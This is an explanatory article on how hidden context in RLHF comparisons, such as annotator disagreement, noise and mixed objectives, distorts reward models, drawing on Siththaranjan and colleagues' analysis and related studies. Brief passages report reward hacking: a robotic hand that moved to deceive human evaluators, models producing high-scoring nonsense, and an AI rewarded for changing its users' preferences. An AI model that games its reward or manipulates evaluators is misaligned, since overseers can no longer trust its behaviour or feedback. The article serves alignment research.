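# Sources of hidden context in RLHF feedback: the analysis by Anand Siththaranjan and co-authors

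## How RLHF learns from comparisons, and what hidden context is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI model to give answers that people prefer. Developers use it to turn a large language model, which starts out as a predictor of text, into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and further training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers.

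Hidden context is information that affects a person's comparison but is not an input to the model that learns the scores. It can include the person's income or the instructions they were following that day. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, formally defined it and traced it to disagreement among annotators, irrational or noisy judgement, feedback given under several objectives, and facts that only the annotator sees. They argue that some hidden context is present in almost every use of RLHF, and that the standard way of learning scores averages over it in a way that nobody chose.

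### The three steps of RLHF

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the AI against that model.

To collect feedback, developers have the AI produce two answers to the same prompt and ask an annotator which is better. Comparing two answers takes less effort than writing a good one or rating an answer's quality with a number. But a comparison gives no precise information about how strongly the annotator felt, so a slight preference and a strong one go into the dataset as the same entry.

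The reward model, usually a neural network, takes a prompt and an answer as input and outputs a single score. Developers normally pool the comparisons from all annotators and fit one reward model to them, without giving it data on who made each choice.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the AI so that its answers score higher on average. Developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often learn to output nonsense that scores well. Human judgement affects this step only through the scores, so if the reward model scores the worse of two answers higher, the AI learns to give that answer. Developers often repeat the whole cycle several times, with fresh comparisons of the newer model's answers.

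### From comparisons to scores

To get from a pile of choices to a score per answer, developers need an assumption about how scores and choices relate. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry-Luce (BTL) model. Suppose each answer has a utility u, a number for how good it is. The probability that an annotator prefers answer a to answer b is then

$$p(a,b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)} + e^{u(b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(a)-u(b))}}$$

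The probability that an annotator picks the answer with the higher utility depends only on the difference between the two utilities. It is 50% when the gap is 0, about 73% when the gap is 1, and about 95% when the gap is 3. Adding 100 to every utility changes none of these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores. The formula allows for error, since an annotator will sometimes pick the worse answer when the gap is small but rarely when it is large.

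Fitting runs the formula backwards. The true utilities are unknown, so a training algorithm looks for the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable (statisticians call this maximum likelihood). For one pair of answers, let p be the share of comparisons that a won and q the share that the current scores predict. The algorithm minimises

$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest when q equals p. Say a won 80% of the time. Scores that predict 50% have a loss of 0.69, scores that predict 80% have a loss of 0.50, and scores that predict 99% have a loss of 0.93, since the 20% of choices that went the other way then look wildly improbable. The best fit puts a above b by the natural logarithm of 80/20, which is about 1.39. So what the fit recovers is how often a won, translated into a gap between scores.

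With many answers, the scores usually cannot match the preferences for every pair. Ten answers have only ten scores but form 45 pairs, so the fitted scores are a compromise among the pairs. They rank the answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of being preferred to the others. If most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of single scores can reproduce all three preferences.

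Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse how a reward model is fitted to comparisons under idealised conditions. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn at random from a finite set of answers, and a reward model flexible enough to give any answer any score. They also add a small penalty on large scores, which ensures that there is always exactly one best set of scores. Without the penalty, an answer that wins every comparison would have no finite best score. In real training, data is limited and the network must estimate scores for answers nobody compared. The idealisation is useful because a fault that persists under these conditions cannot come from too little data or too small a network.

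*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on alternatives to this recipe, still describes RLHF as fitting one score per answer under the Bradley-Terry formula and then optimising the AI against those scores. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI on the comparisons themselves. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives DPO from the same formula by replacing each answer's score with an expression built from the AI's probability of giving that answer. DPO therefore makes the same assumption about how people choose, so dropping the reward model does not remove the problem of hidden context.

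### The definition of hidden context

Under BTL, all annotators share one utility function and disagree only because their choices are partly random. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk on the paper, Hadfield-Menell (2023) used summarisation to show what this leaves out. Developers who collect comparisons of summaries treat the choices as depending only on the quality of the summaries, but the choices may also depend on facts about the annotators that never reach the reward model.

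The formal definition adds a variable z, so the utility of an answer is u(a,z) instead of u(a). Here a is everything the reward model takes as input, and z is everything else that affects the choice. Depending on the application, z might be the annotator's identity or the day of the week. The authors then assume a probability distribution over z, describing how often each value occurs when people give feedback.

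Each comparison now works as follows. Chance draws a value of z. The annotator compares u(a,z) with u(b,z) and picks the larger, or picks at random if the two are equal. The dataset records the winner, and z is lost. Over many comparisons, the share that a wins is

$$p(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[O(a,b,z)\big]$$

where O(a,b,z) is 1 if u(a,z) is larger than u(b,z), 0 if it is smaller, and ½ if they are equal. The symbol E stands for an average over z, with each value weighted by its probability.

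In this definition, fixing z also fixes the choice (ties aside), so all the variation in the data comes from variation in z rather than from a logistic curve. The definition doesn't assume that people are consistent, because z can include a person's momentary lapses. It therefore covers careless annotators as well as principled ones who disagree.

The important feature of the formula is what it averages. O records who won and discards the margin, so a preference by a hair and a preference by a mile both count as 1. Compare this with the expected utility of an answer, which averages the utilities themselves:

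$$\bar{u}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[u(a,z)\big]$$

Expected utility counts the margins in full. A developer who reads a reward model's scores as the average good an answer does is treating them as expected utilities, but the reward model has only had access to the first kind of average.

### The college-admissions example

The authors illustrate the difference with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company trains the chatbot with RLHF on its customers' feedback. Some of the comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

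The paper suggests 80% as the share of high-income users in its example but assigns no utilities, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose that reading about the grant is a slight nuisance to a high-income user, worth −1, and a large benefit to a low-income user, worth +20, and that an answer without the information is worth 0 to everybody.

| User | Share of users | Utility with Pell Grant information | Utility without it | Preferred answer |
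| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-income | 80% | −1 | 0 | without |
| Low-income | 20% | +20 | 0 | with |

Including the grant information has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = +3.2, against 0 for leaving it out. But the answer that includes it loses 80% of its comparisons, so a reward model fitted to this pair scores that answer about 1.39 lower than the one without it. The last step of RLHF then trains the chatbot to stop mentioning the grant. This spares the high-income majority a small annoyance, but the students who needed the money may never hear of it.

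The company could not have detected this problem from the comparisons. If the benefit to low-income users were +1 instead of +20, the expected utility would be −0.6, and leaving the information out would be the better policy on average. The break-even point is +4. But whether the benefit is +1, +20 or +2,000, the dataset is the same, with 80% of the comparisons going one way and 20% the other. Recruiting more annotators from the same customers would only make the 80% estimate more precise.

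+3.2 may not be the right number to care about, because it adds one person's utility to another's, which assumes a common scale, and lets a few people with very intense preferences outvote everyone else. Siththaranjan and colleagues regard expected utility as a natural and often desirable way to combine utilities, but warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. In the Pell Grant case the intense minority has a good claim, but in another case it might be a small group that wants everyone else's answers censored. Either way, the company didn't decide how much each person's preferences should count. Their weight was a result of fitting the model by counting wins.

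The example also shows that a fact is hidden if a particular reward model doesn't receive it, even when the users know it, as the students know their own incomes. If the company recorded income and gave it to the reward model as an input, the model could learn one ranking for high-income users and the opposite ranking for low-income users, and a chatbot given the user's income level could serve both groups. A student who mentions in the prompt that money is tight also supplies part of the missing context.

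Comparisons can favor the option with the lower average value even when they all come from one evaluator. Casper and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator always assigns one type of action a value of 1. The evaluator assigns a second type a value of 10 on 40% of examples, but 0 on the other 60% because they overlook its merits there. The second type averages 4 but loses most comparisons to the first. Here the hidden context, z, is whether the evaluator notices the second type's merits.

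### Where the analysis came from

The paper probably grew out of a summer fellowship. In 2022 Anand Siththaranjan, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, joined the first fellowship run by PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), a programme that pairs researchers from various disciplines with AI alignment mentors. According to his CV, he worked there with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT on the limitations of reward learning from human feedback. Siththaranjan and Cassidy Laidlaw, also at Berkeley, contributed equally to the paper. The three presented a first version, *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, at a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2023. They posted the full paper that December and presented it at ICLR, another major conference, in 2024. Siththaranjan's interests have since moved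 towards game theory and market design, and he began a PhD in economics at Stanford in 2025.

Siththaranjan also co-wrote two other papers on related problems. In one, Casper and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, argue that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They say developers treat differences between evaluators as noise, so "the majority wins". They class this as a fundamental limitation, meaning that a full solution would no longer be a form of RLHF.

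Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study preferences that change over time and that the AI can influence. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences may reward an AI for changing what its users want, and they find flaws in all eight alternative objectives they compare. The hidden-context model assumes that the distribution over z stays the same whatever the AI does. Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption, so an AI can raise its score by giving better answers or by changing the preferences of the people who judge them.

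## The sources of hidden context

In the formal model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, the variable z stands for something different in each of the four sources of hidden context. A developer needs to know what it stands for, because a careless annotator should be handled differently from one who disagrees on principle.

### Four things z can stand for

When annotators disagree, z is the annotator's identity, and u(·,z) is that person's own utility function. For example, one person likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. The developer has to either let the chatbot adapt to each user or choose openly how much weight each group gets.

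Recording who the annotators are recovers only part of z. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, and collected their demographics, moral values and experience of online abuse. People who had experienced more abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. But these traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings, or 7% once the researchers allowed the traits to interact. Most of the variance came from the prompts, which limits what any trait could explain. Even so, knowing all of these traits would give a developer only a rough guide to a person's judgement. Demographics may help even less with specialists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on safety testing of mental-health AI, attributes the disagreement it documents to differing frameworks and norms.

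For irrational or noisy judgement, z is a list of random errors, one for each answer:

$$u(a,z)=\mu(a)+z(a),\qquad z(a)\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

Here μ(a) is what the person really thinks of answer a, and z(a) is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The annotator picks whichever answer has the higher total. The difference between two such errors has variance 2, so the probability of choosing a over b is

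$$p(a,b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A gap of 1 between the true values gives 76%, and a gap of 3 gives 98%. This is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, an old rival of BTL, which gives 73% and 95% for the same gaps. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one, the result is exactly BTL. So the randomness in the standard model is itself a kind of hidden context.

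A developer wants to recover μ and discard the noise z. Averaging over many comparisons recovers the ranking of answers by μ, provided that the noise has the same distribution for every answer. Real carelessness may not meet this condition. Casper and colleagues point out that developers often pay annotators per example, which rewards cutting corners, and that different annotators can make the same mistakes.

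When there are several objectives, z is the instruction the annotator was following. In Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, for example, some comparisons favor the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. A refusal to explain how to pick a lock might lose under an instruction to judge helpfulness and win under one to judge harmlessness, even if the same person makes both choices. The developer should record the instruction, train a separate model for each objective, and then decide how to trade off the objectives.

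Under partial observability, z is a fact about the situation that the annotator knows and the model doesn't, such as the date. Somebody asking for dinner ideas might prefer soup in January and salad in July, and a reward model without the date would learn a compromise that suits neither month. Adding the date to the model's input fixes this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, lists a related problem called annotator drift, in which labels change over time. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. With drift, the date is a proxy for a change in the annotators, which a chatbot has no reason to imitate.

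These categories overlap. In the Pell Grant example, income is part of who the annotator is, so the split looks like disagreement. But income is also a fact about the user's situation that the model lacks. The applicable remedy depends on whether the chatbot can find out the user's income.

### When annotators read "helpful" differently

Suppose two annotators are choosing the more helpful reply to someone who just lost their job. One reply lists practical steps and the other offers sympathy. The annotators choose differently because one takes "helpful" to mean actionable and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

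Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They borrow the term "measurement non-invariance" from psychometrics to describe a question that measures different things in different people. They advise fixing such a question, whereas a real difference in values might justify personalising the chatbot. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a similar point, remarking that annotators who interpret instructions differently "may be labeling according to different objectives implicitly".

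That seems the better classification, and it suggests a test in which both annotators get the same written definition of "helpful". If they now agree, the split came from the objective, and if they still choose differently, they disagree about the answers. Asking them again without a shared definition would not separate the two explanations, because each annotator can apply a private definition consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews, or statistical checks on whether a question works differently across groups.

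Vague instructions make such splits likely. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, cites OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator could reasonably interpret those words according to company policy, community standards or personal judgment. Coyne suspects that such confusion partly explains why RLHF annotators often agree so little. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose choosing a context first and then judging the answers within it, which makes part of the hidden context z an input.

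### Biases that everyone shares

Suppose that every annotator likes long answers, including padded ones. The comparisons will be consistently wrong, and the reward model will learn to favour padding. This is a serious fault, but by definition it isn't hidden context, because the bias does not vary with z and the reward model has access to the length of an answer. The model learns a universal preference for length in the same way as it would learn one for accuracy.

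Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, note that earlier work found an aggregate bias towards long answers, but that individual annotators often disagree about how much detail they want. The average preference for length is then a shared bias, and the variation around it is hidden context. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends evaluations that control for length, which would help with the shared bias but would not reconcile people who want different amounts of detail.

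The same reasoning applies when annotators see too little. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robotic hand from two-dimensional images. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move into the viewers' line of sight, where it looked as though it was reaching the object. The annotators did not know the hand's true position, so it could not influence their choices. The position was therefore not hidden context by the definition, even though the annotators' ignorance of it ruined the feedback.

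### What people disagree about in real datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets with several judgements per pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers derived preferences from the scores. After excluding pairs where every annotator was nearly indifferent, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 omitted pairs with high disagreement.

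The researchers developed a list of ten causes by reading 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they agreed. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
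| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the AI's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

They conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence over 75% of disagreements, and that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

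These causes don't exactly match the four sources. Differences in aesthetic taste are ordinary disagreement. Disagreement over complexity may come from partial observability, since the right technical level depends on what the reader already knows. One unclear prompt asked the AI to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described the server in the first person and the other displayed a command prompt, and both are fair readings of the request. When annotators disagree about refusals, they may be trading off helpfulness against safety.

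The researchers inferred the causes of disagreement by reading the answers, which is a weakness in the evidence. Annotators may have been reacting to something other than length, even when one answer is much longer and length seems the obvious explanation for a split. A single round of judgements also doesn't show which differences are persistent disagreement, meaning differences that remain when the same people judge the same answers again.

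The format of the question can also exaggerate conflict. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and three judges. On 79% of prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to at least two judges. A pairwise comparison would have forced people who accepted both responses to pick one, and some of their picks would have looked like disagreement.

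Chua and colleagues argue that the alternatives often reflect different but valid points of view. For example, Malaysia's independence can refer to Malaya's independence in 1957 or the formation of the larger federation in 1963. The 79% figure only weakly supports this argument. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. The reasons participants wrote down are better evidence.

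### Whether a rating records a preference at all

Someone who reverses a judgement may have made a mistake, or may never have had a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues think RLHF research has neglected the second possibility. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotators' responses into four types and illustrate them with cases where one person scored the same answer more than once.

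| Type | What lies behind the response | Example, scored out of 100 | Suggested treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitude | No preference; the task demands an answer | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
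| Measurement artefact | Confusion or a faulty task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | Use for training; represent differences |

The Kanye West case shows why a reversal need not be an error. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the annotator's score depends on which thought comes to mind. In the formal model, that thought is z. The Gaussian noise model fits this case badly because its errors are independent across answers, whereas an annotator who is thinking about evasiveness will mark down every evasive answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that developers can reasonably train on, but they object to treating a response with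 no preference behind it in the same way.

To measure how common inconsistency is, they searched two datasets for pairs of similar prompts that the same annotator had scored. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot answers by people from 75 countries, and PluriHarms contains the harm ratings that Li and colleagues collected. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report that 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673) were inconsistent.

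Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical answers, and people can reasonably score different answers differently. The rate rose to about 54% in a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included. The PluriHarms figure comes from seven pairs of prompts, four of which the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness. On the three pairs they judged equivalent, 29% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30. These are better estimates of inconsistency, but they come from very few prompts.

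The equivalent pairs also show that rewording a request can have two different effects. Two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm ratings of 80 and 65. The wording is part of a reward model's input, so the model could learn this average difference as if it were a real difference in harm. Two requests about reverse-engineering software averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators scored them more than 30 points apart. Their reactions went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out, as one would expect with hidden context.

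Ghafouri and colleagues examined more closely the 44 cases in PRISM in which the prompt, the answer and the AI model were all identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), four as measurement artefacts (9%) and one as a genuine preference (2%). These percentages cannot be generalised to RLHF data as a whole, since the researchers selected all 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, as expected from their criteria. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

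Siththaranjan and co-authors claim that annotators' inconsistency biases safety judgements. For each annotator, they measured how much the harm ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They also report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

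Both results are open to doubt. Li and colleagues wrote the PluriHarms prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who gives a mild question about self-harm a low score and a dangerous one a high score is doing the job well, but this measure counts the variation as inconsistency. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect a difference between people who distinguish degrees of harm and people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as harmful.

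The 18.6% figure comes from simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels of consistent annotators changed the majority label on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators changed it on 11. These add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure seems to be the sum of the two experiments' results. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators would by itself change the majority label on about 11% of prompts.

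One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' position is that a richer statistical model, with separate noise parameters for each annotator, could absorb the inconsistencies. They agree that it might, but say it would still fail to separate responses that developers should discard from responses that are informative when the wording stays fixed. Another objection is that errors average out over a large dataset. They reply that systematic errors do not, which is right in principle, but their main evidence of a systematic error is the doubtful 13-point gap.

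Inattention could also explain the inconsistencies. Siththaranjan and co-authors respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with wording and content. This reply is more convincing for the reactor prompts than for the greeting, where someone who passed every check could still have moved the slider carelessly. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. They expect human feedback to remain central to safety training and personalisation, though some critics expect it to matter less as developers train on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are across RLHF datasets, or whether filtering by consistency produces a better reward model.

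### When disagreement counts as error

Even stable judgements can count as errors, depending on why the developer asked for them. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

Suppose that 60% of annotators find a joke offensive and 40% don't. If their role is to extend the designers' judgement, any annotator who disagrees with the designers is wrong. OpenAI took this approach with InstructGPT, where it counted against annotators if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. If the annotators are providing evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, disagreement is again noise, and a majority vote may remove it well. But if they are providing evidence about what the community finds offensive, the 60–40 split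 is itself the evidence, and a majority vote would discard it.

Under the authority model, annotators can disagree without either side being mistaken. They resemble a small legislature, and the developer needs a fair procedure for settling their differences. Coyne advises against judging quality by how much annotators agree, both in this case and when the aim is to learn what the community prefers.

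The annotators' role also affects whether a developer should filter out inconsistent ones. In a factual task, removing people who contradict themselves is ordinary quality control. Under the authority model, however, annotators are entitled to decide because they are a representative sample of the public. If the less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators really is more permissive, removing them would leave a stricter panel that no longer represents the public.

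## Why a single score merges the sources

Suppose that annotators prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons. Very different situations could produce that figure.

| Situation | Why A wins 60% of comparisons | Suitable response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | Everyone slightly prefers A but judges noisily | Train the chatbot to give A |
| Disagreement | 60% of annotators firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B | Adapt to each user, or choose openly how much weight each group gets |
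| Two objectives | 60% of labels were for helpfulness, where A always wins, and 40% for harmlessness, where B always wins | Train a model for each objective, then decide the trade-off |

If A and B are the only answers, fitting the BTL model without a penalty on large scores puts A above B by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, in all three situations. With two objectives, this gap depends on how many labels of each kind the developer ordered. If 60% of the labels had been for harmlessness, B would have scored higher than A, even with every annotator's judgments unchanged.

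### Scores follow the Borda count

With more answers, the fitted scores follow the Borda count, as noted earlier. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.1, where the Borda count of an answer is

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal A}p(a,b)$$

where |𝒜| is the number of answers and p(a,b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b. The sum includes a comparison of a with itself, which counts as ½. In an election, the equivalent rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

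The proof starts from the best fit, where no small change to any score can reduce the loss. Without the penalty on large scores, each answer's predicted average win rate must then equal its actual one. If the prediction were too low, raising that answer's score would improve the fit. All answers face the same set of opponents, so the predicted average depends only on the answer's own score and rises with it. An answer with a higher actual average must therefore have a higher score. The penalty adds a term that also rises with the score, so the order stays the same.

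The mathematics is much older than RLHF. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the matching of predicted and actual win rates back to a 1929 publication by Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues add the application to hidden context. The hidden variable z affects the scores only through the win rates, so situations with the same win rates get the same scores.

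One of the theorem's idealised conditions, that pairs are chosen uniformly at random, matters even with unlimited data, as Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user judge three answers, whose average values are 4.5, 5 and 4. The developer samples the first two equally often. The second answer ranks above the first when the third makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives, but below it when the third makes up 4%. The first answer beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats the third only 52% of the time, so extra comparisons with the third help the first.

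Uneven sampling is likely because language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-duplicates can change the scores of unrelated answers. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but the developer must first decide how to measure similarity.

### When the reward model cannot score freely

A real reward model computes every score with the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features. They prove that such a model, once fitted, can rank an answer below one that every annotator likes less. The Borda count never does this. If everyone prefers A to B, anyone who prefers B to a third answer also prefers A to that answer, so A has the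 higher Borda count.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example that helps explain the failure. In this version, which adds illustrative numbers, a single annotator values an answer at half the value of its first feature plus the full value of its second.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | Value to the annotator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
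| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The only annotator prefers C to B. Suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Both of A's comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight there. C then scores about −0.01 and B scores 0, so the model wrongly ranks B above C. With several annotators, disagreement can limit the weights in a similar way, because a large gap between two scores fits the data poorly when people disagree about which answer is better.

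Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible models can fail in the same way, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. Their examples are constructed, so they don't show how often a large reward model makes this mistake. The choice of data may also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under idealised assumptions, weighted-sum models avoid the failure when comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in feature space. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead changes the fitting algorithm, and reports fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences than with the linear BTL model.

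### When merging is harmless

Under some conditions, the scores rank answers by expected utility, as a developer might hope. Write the utility of an answer as its average plus a residual, which depends on the hidden context:

$$u(a,z)=\bar u(a)+\epsilon(a)$$

Theorem 3.2 of Siththaranjan and colleagues states that the two rankings agree if the residuals are independent across answers and all have the same distribution. The theorem also requires, as a technical condition, that small differences between residuals sometimes occur.

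To see why, suppose A has a higher average utility than B. Their residuals follow the same distribution, so A beats any third answer at least as often as B does. A also beats B more than half the time, so it has the higher Borda count. The opening noise example meets these conditions if the annotators' errors are independent and normally distributed. The theorem guarantees only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps.

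Disagreement between people usually violates the conditions. In the Pell Grant example, the answer with grant information has a residual of −4.2 for high-income users and +16.8 for low-income users, while the other answer's residual is always zero. Inconsistency within one person can also violate them, as in the Kanye West case from Ghafouri and colleagues, where the errors are not independent. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the ranking may still be right when they are not met.

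### What comparisons cannot reveal

Proposition 3.3 shows that the scores can go wrong even when, unlike in the Pell Grant example, most people prefer the answer with higher expected utility.

| Answer | Utility | Expected utility | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 in 60% of cases, otherwise 0 | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 in 90% of cases, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | Always 2 | 2 | 0.33 |

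B is worth 1 only when A is worth 0, so A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. In every pair, the majority picks the answer with the higher expected utility. But B gets the highest score because it beats C so often. If the developer removed C, A would come first.

A different rule would rank A first here. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward model. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat by majority, and A beats both of its rivals. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out in an appendix that a developer could instead learn the win rates first and choose a voting rule afterwards. But no rule based on majorities would help the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, because most users prefer the answer that leaves them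 out.

Theorem 3.4 shows that the problem is not limited to any particular rule. In two hypothetical worlds, A is always worth 0 and the annotators fall into two equal groups.

| World | Value of B to one half | Value of B to the other half | Expected utility of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Second | +1 | −3 | −1 |

B is better than A on average in the first world and worse in the second, but it wins exactly half of its comparisons with A in both. A method that always gives the same output for the same data must therefore rank A and B incorrectly in at least one world, however many comparisons it has.

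The proof assumes that annotators always choose the answer they value more. Shirali and colleagues prove that the impossibility remains for any continuous model of noisy choice, provided that there are at least two types of user and nobody records who gave which label. This holds even though people choose more consistently when their preference is strong, so noisy choices carry some information about strength. When the data show which labels came from the same annotator, two comparisons from each are enough to recover the mix of types under certain conditions, according to Halpern and colleagues.

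### Why strong preferences count for little

Proposition 3.5 rewrites the Borda count in a way that shows what happens to strong preferences:

$$BC(a)=\mathbb E_z\big[F_{u|z}(u(a,z))\big]$$

For a person with hidden context z, F is the percentile of answer a in that person's own ranking, meaning the share of all answers they value less than a, with ties counting as half. The Borda count averages these percentiles across people, whereas expected utility averages how much people value the answer.

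A percentile cannot exceed 100%, so once an answer is somebody's favourite, valuing it more has no further effect. If a person's utilities are roughly normally distributed, the percentile curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. An answer that improves from average to one standard deviation above average rises from the 50th percentile to the 84th, but one that improves from two standard deviations above average to three rises by only about two percentile points. The scores therefore give little weight to a minority with a lot at stake.

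Shirali and colleagues illustrate the effect with summaries of different lengths, judged by three equally common types of user.

| Summary | Users who want long summaries | Users who want short summaries | Users who slightly prefer medium | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda count, because it wins just over 50% of its comparisons with each of the others. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". Halpern and colleagues more neutrally describe it as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. A developer who wants one default length might reasonably choose medium, because nobody values it at zero.

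Giving less weight to extreme utilities hurts the students who need the Pell Grant, but it also limits the influence of the small, extreme groups that Siththaranjan and colleagues warn against catering to. Theorem 3.4 implies that a developer cannot tell from anonymous comparisons alone which case applies.

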